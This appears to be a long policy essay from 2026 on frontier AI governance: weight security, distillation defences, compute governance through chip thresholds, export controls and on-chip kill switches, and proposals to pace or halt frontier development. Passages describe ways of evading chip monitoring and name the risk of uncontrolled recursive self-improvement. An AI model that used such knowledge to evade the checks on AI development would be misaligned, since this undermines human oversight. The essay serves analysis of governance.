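The group prefers the first option because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Under this option, outside experts could check a company's safety claims, and governments would not have to depend on the company's own staff for technical advice. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods that their competitors would immediately see. But the group's members say they are not security experts, and they expect leading companies and much of the US government to oppose the plan. They also recognise that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

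Someone who shares their timelines but doubts that China would keep such an agreement could reasonably conclude the opposite. Without the agreement, publishing every method would help rivals build models that nobody inspects. This disagreement is about international politics, so better forecasts of AI progress would do little to resolve it.

### Openness and brittleness

Supporters of open development object that security leaves a few companies in control of the best models. Defenders of security can reply that guarding unreleased weights doesn't settle whether to release them. RAND makes the same distinction, since securing copies of a model that anyone can download is pointless. The reply works for a company that intends to release its weights, but it won't satisfy people who think powerful models should be open by default.

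Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, warn against relying on scarcity. Their warning applies to model weights too, because a government that counted on secrecy might neglect hospitals and power grids, leaving them unprepared when a model leaked. Open models may also make theft less important. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's report thinks GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, is already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation.

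Supporters of weight security can answer that a delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. Securing weights also does not restrict what others may build, unlike a licence or a ban on open models, so a company can protect its weights while the government prepares for leaks. These two efforts compete mainly for money and attention, and the competition is serious only when security is very expensive.

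### Distillation

Even perfect protection of weights would not prevent distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack an AI company, because a rival can do it through an ordinary customer account.

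Distillation gives the copier less than stealing the weights does. The copier still has to pay for training, and the new model may be worse than the original, especially at tasks the collected answers did not cover. But a rival does not need an exact copy to catch up. A record of how a model reasons and uses tools can be particularly useful, because the new model learns from it how to work through a long task.

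Anthropic has tried to make its outputs less useful for training other models. It shows customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites much of what its Fable 5 model writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, the company trained other models on the altered text. Those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on the original text, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

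Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning, as a defense against distillation, also limits what researchers and customers can learn about how the model reached an answer. Anthropic expects that blocking distillation and checking customers' identities will make stealing the weights more attractive, because the alternatives will be harder. A company that takes these measures therefore has more reason to protect its weights.

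The issue became a political dispute in September 2026, when the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

People disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, stricter control of customer accounts could restore part of the American lead. If most of it comes from the developers' own work, such controls would achieve much less and would inconvenience legitimate customers. Evidence of large-scale distillation does not settle this, because a company can copy a great deal and still owe most of its progress to its own research. Neither account is an argument for SL5, since the alleged copying did not require stolen weights.

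### Protection against criminals and against states

Securing model weights against criminals has the widest support. It protects a company's property and customers, so it can be worth paying for even if the chance of catastrophe is zero. Anthropic promises this level of security whatever its competitors do, and RAND's experts disagreed only about details of the SL3 measures. Supporters of open development would not want it for models whose weights are already public, but they have little reason to oppose it for other models.

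Support for protecting weights against states depends more on a person's forecasts and politics. Someone who expects AI to transform the balance of power within two years may accept isolated data centres and slower research, while someone who expects decades of gradual change will probably prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Even Kokotajlo's group would accept the burden only to protect weights, not most research. The policy Anthropic now relies on would base security on the most capable attackers outside a credible shared safety regime, so companies or countries inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. A successful international agreement could therefore make some of the most expensive security unnecessary.

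AI is also narrowing the gap between what criminals and states can do. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network unaided for less than $200, which no model could do when RAND assigned attackers to levels in 2024. A criminal group using a similar model without safeguards might manage attacks that once required a government. To keep the promise that most people support, companies may soon need some of the SL4 measures they have so far declined to guarantee.

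## Compute governance and the views that reject it

Compute governance uses control over AI chips and data centres, or information about them, to shape AI development. A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model, and a developer who starts from scratch needs thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for compute governance at length. Its 19 authors included Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and GovAI.

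### Why chips looked like a usable lever

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy once it is public. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects with four properties that make them easier to govern.

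Large collections of chips are detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can refuse to let others use them. A chip doing one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time.

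Computing power can also be measured. Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An inspector can check that figure against the hardware, since a run of that size would take about 65 days on 16,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

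The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. Chip design has since become less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. But TSMC also manufactures TPUs, so a few governments can still influence most of the supply.

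Sastry and colleagues also explain why rules on how people use AI would not be enough. Training takes a huge cluster, but one copy of the finished model can run on relatively few chips, which are very hard to find. Once the weights have spread, a government can no longer identify everyone running the model, so it has to act earlier, while development still needs enough hardware to be visible.

### How the instruments work

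A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must tell the government about a model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

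In October 2022 the United States began using export controls to limit sales of advanced chips to China. The first rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on an existing chip and selling it as the A800, and in October 2023 the government rewrote the rules to cover it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule capping chip sales to most other countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than the ones it had designed to comply with the controls, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

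A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them, so some people want cloud providers to check their customers as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. A customer could evade such checks by using shell companies or spreading its work among several providers. Splitting up one large training run is difficult because the chips must exchange data constantly, but a company can easily divide up hundreds of small experiments.

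On-chip mechanisms build controls into the hardware. To confirm a chip's location, for example, a trusted server can send it a message that only that chip can sign. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Sastry and colleagues describe more intrusive designs. Manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that small groups work at full speed but nobody can join thousands into one training cluster. They could also design chips that can take part in a large training run only if several parties approve. Some of these ideas still need basic research.

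Finally, governments could agree by treaty to cap the size of training runs. Each country would declare its large stocks of chips, and inspectors would count them, compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records and monitor activity at the biggest data centres. The treaty would work only if few chips went uncounted.

### One lever and opposite aims

Sastry and colleagues agree that chips give governments a way to influence AI development. The possible uses of compute governance they list include slowing AI progress, spreading AI development more evenly among countries, and building a joint international AI megaproject, but they say their views "vary significantly" on which of these, if any, would be desirable.

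People with the national-competition view want to use it to keep a lead over China. Their ideal policy leaves American companies free to buy as many chips as they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants the reverse. In a 2023 article for TIME he called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The same instruments therefore look very different to the two groups:

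| Instrument | To keep a national lead | To be able to stop everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | Show the government what its own companies and their rivals can do | Warn that any developer is approaching a dangerous level |
| Export controls | Deny chips to China and sell them to allies | Slow one country while the others continue |
| Cloud checks | Keep Chinese customers off American chips | Find anyone training a dangerous model |
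| On-chip mechanisms | Locate and disable smuggled chips | Halt any large run, including American ones |
| Treaty caps | Acceptable only if the lead survives | The main goal |

A chip that needs several parties' approval could give one of the keys to Beijing. Supporters of a treaty might insist on that, since China would not trust a switch that only Washington controlled, but an American official trying to stay ahead of China would never accept it. Treaty supporters and such officials would have to settle this conflict before anyone could design the hardware.

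Export controls could also make a treaty harder to reach, because they encourage China to build a chip industry that outsiders cannot monitor. Supporters can reply that the controls give the United States something to trade, such as access to chips in return for inspections. Someone who fears both China and losing control of AI has another reason to support the controls, since a country that is well ahead can slow down for safety without being overtaken. However, the controls do not require American companies with a lead to slow down.

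### Objections to restricting chips

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case against nonproliferation also applies to chips. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training costs fall, because smaller and smaller sites would need monitoring.

Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes a milder view of export controls. They point out that countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods to protect a lead in innovation, and say that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. But they still fear that if a country relies on scarcity, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could suddenly leave it exposed.

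Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison with uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison because they see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. They overstate the case, since chips are a bottleneck for anyone who wants to train the largest models. The better objection is that chips become less of a bottleneck over time. The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year, while a bomb needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago.

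Supporters of open development object that compute governance would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI development would give too much power to those allowed to continue. If only approved companies can train strong models, everyone else depends on those companies and on the officials who approve them. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance risks centralising power, threatening privacy and leaking commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically and protecting people's rights with proper procedures. The exemption would spare universities and start-ups as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train.

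Nvidia opposes both strict export limits and remote control of its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He argues that the controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market, and that the United States gains more if the world's developers, including China's, build on American hardware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit.

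Huang's company loses sales under the controls, but that doesn't refute his argument. The Chinese government was already subsidising domestic chips before 2022, so the controls did not create its desire for independence, although they may have strengthened it. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. This suggests that Chinese hardware was still well behind four years after the controls began. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the controls, because it covers only two sites and doesn't show China's total capacity or what that capacity would have been without the controls.

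The security objection is harder to answer, since any mechanism that lets an official disable a chip could also let an attacker do it. Checking a chip's location is less dangerous because it doesn't require the ability to turn the chip off.

The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. In October 2022 its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. A few days later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials may have had commercial motives for asking, but their suspicion illustrates Reber's point that customers will avoid chips they think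 a foreign government can switch off.

China mainly objects to unequal rules. That objection doesn't rule out a cap that binds both countries, though China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### Objections to training thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds on training compute in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, because developers have found better data and training methods. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer. A small specialised model for biology may be more dangerous than a large chatbot. She wrote that governments had chosen their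 thresholds without good evidence that risk rises sharply at those points.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) offers a good reply, defending thresholds as a first filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny. A developer who crosses the threshold has to notify the government and test the model, and the test results help determine what further precautions it needs. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Hooker similarly recommended thresholds that move with the models released each year and a risk score that includes more than compute. She and the supporters of thresholds differ mostly over whether a flawed filter is better than none. Flagging a harmless model creates some paperwork for its developer, but missing a dangerous one may lead officials to assume it is safe.

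Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their 2025 paper on entity-based regulation suggested a company's total spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A company's security, its treatment of whistleblowers and its internal use of AI affect all of its models, so it makes little sense for legal duties to depend on how many operations it took to train one of them. The approach would also cover a company that makes a very capable small model, if the company itself is big.

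Entity-based regulation has the opposite weakness. It could miss a small company that copies a large one's methods, or a new laboratory that has rich backers but hasn't spent much yet. Legislators can combine the two tests, as California did in SB 53, which places its main duties only on developers that exceed a revenue threshold and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include which companies to cover among the choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risk.

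### How fast a threshold erodes

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a level of ability takes C operations to reach today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C / g^t

operations. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model with little more than a quarter of the 10^25 operations that trigger the EU's presumption. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

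| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until the model falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

The cost of training matters as much as the number of operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the first model costs about $140 million to train. Its equivalent two years later costs about $4 million, even if chips get no cheaper. The think tank CNAS earlier estimated that, with hardware also getting cheaper, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

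These averages may overstate how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with a modest budget would then get less than the sixfold yearly gain.

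By December 2024, a model that rivalled leading American models on many tests had been trained with less compute than the EU's threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it must first identify the model.

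On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. Outsiders can count the chips in a data centre, but they have evidently been bad at estimating how many operations were used to train a particular model.

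These figures matter for California's SB 53, which would not cover a company that trained all its models with less than 10^26 operations, however large its revenue. The law probably still covers Anthropic. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded the threshold. The law requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

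Compute thresholds also become less meaningful because developers increasingly improve their models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when officials drafted the AI Act. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and on synthetic data and distillation. Rules often don't count the compute used for these methods.

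Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Kaplan's figures. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored much lower on the index, 137 against 149. How people use a model also matters. The AI Security Institute found that AI agents can complete harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, and no training threshold can account for that extra power.

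A regulator could keep pace by lowering the threshold. Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that his ceiling should move down as training became more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the EU's threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 operations in two years. On the same assumptions about chips, a run of that size costs less than $400,000. Many universities and start-ups could afford one, so the rule would soon reach the people whom Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt. Leaving the threshold unchanged would spare them, but more and more models with the abilities it was meant to identify would fall below it.

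### What large stocks of chips still decide

In the same post, Kaplan described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his figures on training, because a company may run thousands of experiments to find a method that makes its final training run cheap. A law that counts only the final run does not cover those experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, in which software progress is proportional to

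labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes work by AI systems. If AI quadruples a company's research labour while its computing power stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If computing power also quadruples, progress speeds up fourfold. A limit on research compute would therefore remove much of the benefit of automated researchers. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, and Tadepalli puts it below 50% once he allows for the extra computing power that would have accompanied it. The exponents are rough guesses, though he thinks the main result doesn't depend on this particular equation. It would be weaker if AI systems learned to get the same information from much smaller experiments.

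Controlling large stocks of chips also affects how many copies of a model a company can run. A small group with a few hundred chips might use one capable model for an attack, but it could not run millions of AI workers or keep up with the leading companies in research.

Large stocks of chips give much less control over who can reach a fixed level of ability. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year, so someone hiding chips from inspectors would need about 8,000 of them to train a model with 10^26 operations in that time. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, about 220 chips would be enough to train an equivalent model two years later. Broadcom's TPU shipments in a single quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, which run at roughly that speed. To prevent such a model, inspectors could at first lose track of no more than one in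 250 of those chips, and two years later no more than one in 9,000.

The user backslashN raises this problem for Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic progress public while monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. If leading models already need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may already be enough to build them, or may be soon. The danger is greatest when the methods are public, because a violator can then skip the expensive experiments. Keeping the methods secret would slow a violator down, but it would also remove the outside scrutiny the plan was supposed to provide. A treaty might still prevent a country from secretly building the world's most advanced model, since that would take far more chips, but it could not long prevent a country from matching earlier leading models.

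These results favour measuring a company's total computing power and what it is used for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three measures, one of which is how they allocate compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would go further and limit how much compute companies may use to make AI more capable. They would exempt some safety research and outside customers' use, and would count doubtful cases as capability work so that companies could not avoid the limit by renaming projects. Such a limit would need auditors inside the companies, because metering a data centre doesn't show whether an experiment is for safety or capability.

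A rule that covered only the best-known developers would leave out most AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. It also reports that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a fixed limit on data centre size would need regular revision.

### A consensus within one community

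The four worldviews never agreed on compute governance. By early 2024, many people concerned with AI safety agreed that chips were the easiest part of AI development to govern, a belief that Sastry and colleagues stated most fully. Even among them, support varied by measure. The expert surveys of 2023 and 2024 both found weaker support for registering large training runs than for audits or information security.

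Most of the powerful supporters of export controls in Washington wanted to stay ahead of China. For a few years, they supported many of the same restrictions as people who feared losing control of AI, which made the agreement look broader than it was. Policy since then has depended heavily on who was in office. Within a year of returning to power, Trump revoked the reporting threshold, withdrew the limits on most other countries and approved sales of a stronger chip to China. This is imperfect evidence, because new presidents often reverse their predecessors' policies whatever the merits, but a measure that people of every worldview supported should have been easier to keep.

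Narayanan and Kapoor accept transparency rules, Ball accepts identity checks on large buyers of computing power, and Anthropic is willing to publish how it allocates its compute. Requiring the largest developers to report their total computing power might therefore win wider support than any limit on chips. Nvidia and the Chinese government would still have reason to oppose a public register of chip owners if they expected American officials to use it to enforce the next round of export controls.

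## Proposals to slow frontier AI development

Proposals to slow frontier AI are a harder test of whether people with different forecasts will act together than proposals for transparency rules or outside audits. Those measures cost a large AI company little, whereas a company that slows down can lose revenue and its lead over competitors.

### Two earlier calls to stop

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

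Some people refused to sign because the letter asked for too little, and others because it asked for too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) that the signatories exaggerated what the models could do, and that locking models down would make it harder to deal with the harm they were already causing. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

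In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which replaced the fixed period with two conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Dean Ball said publicly that he had declined to sign because the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He argued that someone would need permission to build superintelligence in order to show that it was safe, and he feared that this would be a government body with a monopoly.

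The range of signatories is impressive, but many of them gave up little by signing. A person who thinks superintelligence is a century away can support the ban without losing anything they expect to see in their lifetime. Their signature doesn't show whether they would accept limits on the models companies are building now.

### What the 2026 proposals would do

The AI company employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these tools as a precaution in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier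 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it was time to slow frontier AI development. He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could check whether companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

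Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and host embedded evaluators. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could make much longer. During this period, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Amodei meant the waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without people understanding or controlling the process.

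On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on the limits and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

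Plan A, proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in July, calls for the longest delay. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can delay it until the world is ready.

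| Proposal | Trigger | Measure of capability | Wait | Enforcer | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | A future need to slow down | None specified | None specified | To be worked out with US government support | Part of an international effort |
| Amodei, September | AI progress is already too fast | Evaluators' judgement | No fixed period, but a year or two would help greatly | Embedded evaluators, then agreements among companies | Seek coordination and keep export controls |
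| Amodei, November | A much more capable model, or one that crosses a danger threshold without better safeguards | Thresholds still to be defined | 60–90 days before using a new model for AI research, with possible extensions | A government agency | Stay ahead and tighten chip controls |
| Altman and Brockman, November | A model reaches an agreed limit | Text prediction, alongside other measurements | Until safeguards are adequate | Mainly the developers | Acknowledges countries' security interest in leading systems |
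| Plan A, July | A US–China agreement | Mainly computing power and its use | About ten years | Both governments | An equal party |

### Slowing down, stopping and being able to stop

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls in his November essay.

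Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, while Amodei suggests that one or two more years could greatly reduce it. They therefore draw different conclusions from America's short lead over China. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), which he thinks limits how long the United States can safely slow down alone. Lifland concludes that a domestic slowdown cannot be enough, so Washington should pause first to show Beijing that it is serious about a deal.

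Lifland and Amodei are closer on what to do if China refuses. Lifland would then let development resume as slowly as possible without falling behind, while also trying to slow China down. But he still asks much more of companies at the outset than Amodei does, since they would have to stop before anyone knew whether negotiations would succeed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to build the ability to halt AI development and then use it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher call that ability an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous development. The argument for preparing early has wider appeal than the argument for an immediate halt. If dangerous AI capabilities appear suddenly and officials don't know where the chips are or have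 no authority over them, it will be too late to start building an Off Switch. Even someone who considers such an emergency unlikely might want one as insurance.

However, an institution able to stop every large training run would also have great power over research and business, and Narayanan and Kapoor would worry about what officials might do with that power when there was no emergency. Support for an off switch therefore depends partly on who would control it.

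MIRI's draft treaty proposes a full halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, and research that brings superintelligence closer. A run at that limit costs only about $1.4 million with chips renting for $2 an hour. The United States and China would lead the agreement and verify it largely by tracking chips. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. Lifland considers the treaty an acceptable alternative to Plan A, so on this point the AI Futures Project is closer to MIRI than to Amodei.

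### The dispute over a yardstick

Developers can agree on a limit only if they can measure when a model reaches it. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The test gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p

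perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute, because it falls when developers find better methods as well as when they use more chips. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they would show competitors where the company stood. Pachocki proposes that companies combine perplexity with other measurements and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

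Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and offered to work together on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. It does not account for reinforcement learning, so a company that reached the limit could move its effort there and keep making its models more capable.

A common limit would also require a common test. OpenAI tested its models on a private collection of its own code, which competitors cannot use. If companies published a shared collection, they could train their models on it or on very similar text and raise their scores without a comparable gain in ability. Independent evaluators could reduce this problem by keeping the test secret and running it inside each company.

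Perplexity is also a poor measure for Altman and Brockman's stated goal of limiting how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next token better than humans did. A regulator therefore can't infer from a low perplexity how far a model exceeds people at planning, research or persuasion.

The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. The government could impose such a cap before anyone agreed on how dangerous a model was. Amodei would instead impose restrictions when a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. Lifland doubts that risk assessment is advanced enough to settle the disputes his approach would cause. A cap avoids some of those disputes but could stop harmless work, so it appeals much less to people who expect little danger from the research.

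### Objections from outside the safety camp

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to serve their own interests, often by making it harder for others to compete. The charge applies to some extent to compulsory testing by licensed organisations, which an established company can afford more easily than a new one. It applies less well to the waiting period, because the company with the best model gains most from using it for research and so loses most by having to wait.

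Other parts of Amodei's plan count against the charge. He opposes a broad federal override of state safety laws and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company looking mainly for protection would usually want a single national standard and immunity for complying with it. None of this proves that Amodei's motives are purely public-spirited, since tighter controls on chips for China would also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors.

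Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, argued against extraordinary interventions in 2026, and their argument applies to the waiting period as well as to a pause. The Hugging Face intrusion weakens this objection a little because it showed that unreleased models can harm outsiders, but it did not show that they can cause a catastrophe.

People with the normal-technology view might find a 90-day wait easier to accept than a pause. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, society loses little when a company waits three months before using a model for research. They would also expect little benefit from the wait, because they think the main limits on AI lie outside the laboratory. The permanent power to impose such waits may matter more to them than the 90 days.

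### What the companies have done

Anthropic acted first on some of Amodei's proposals. It gave embedded evaluators access and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

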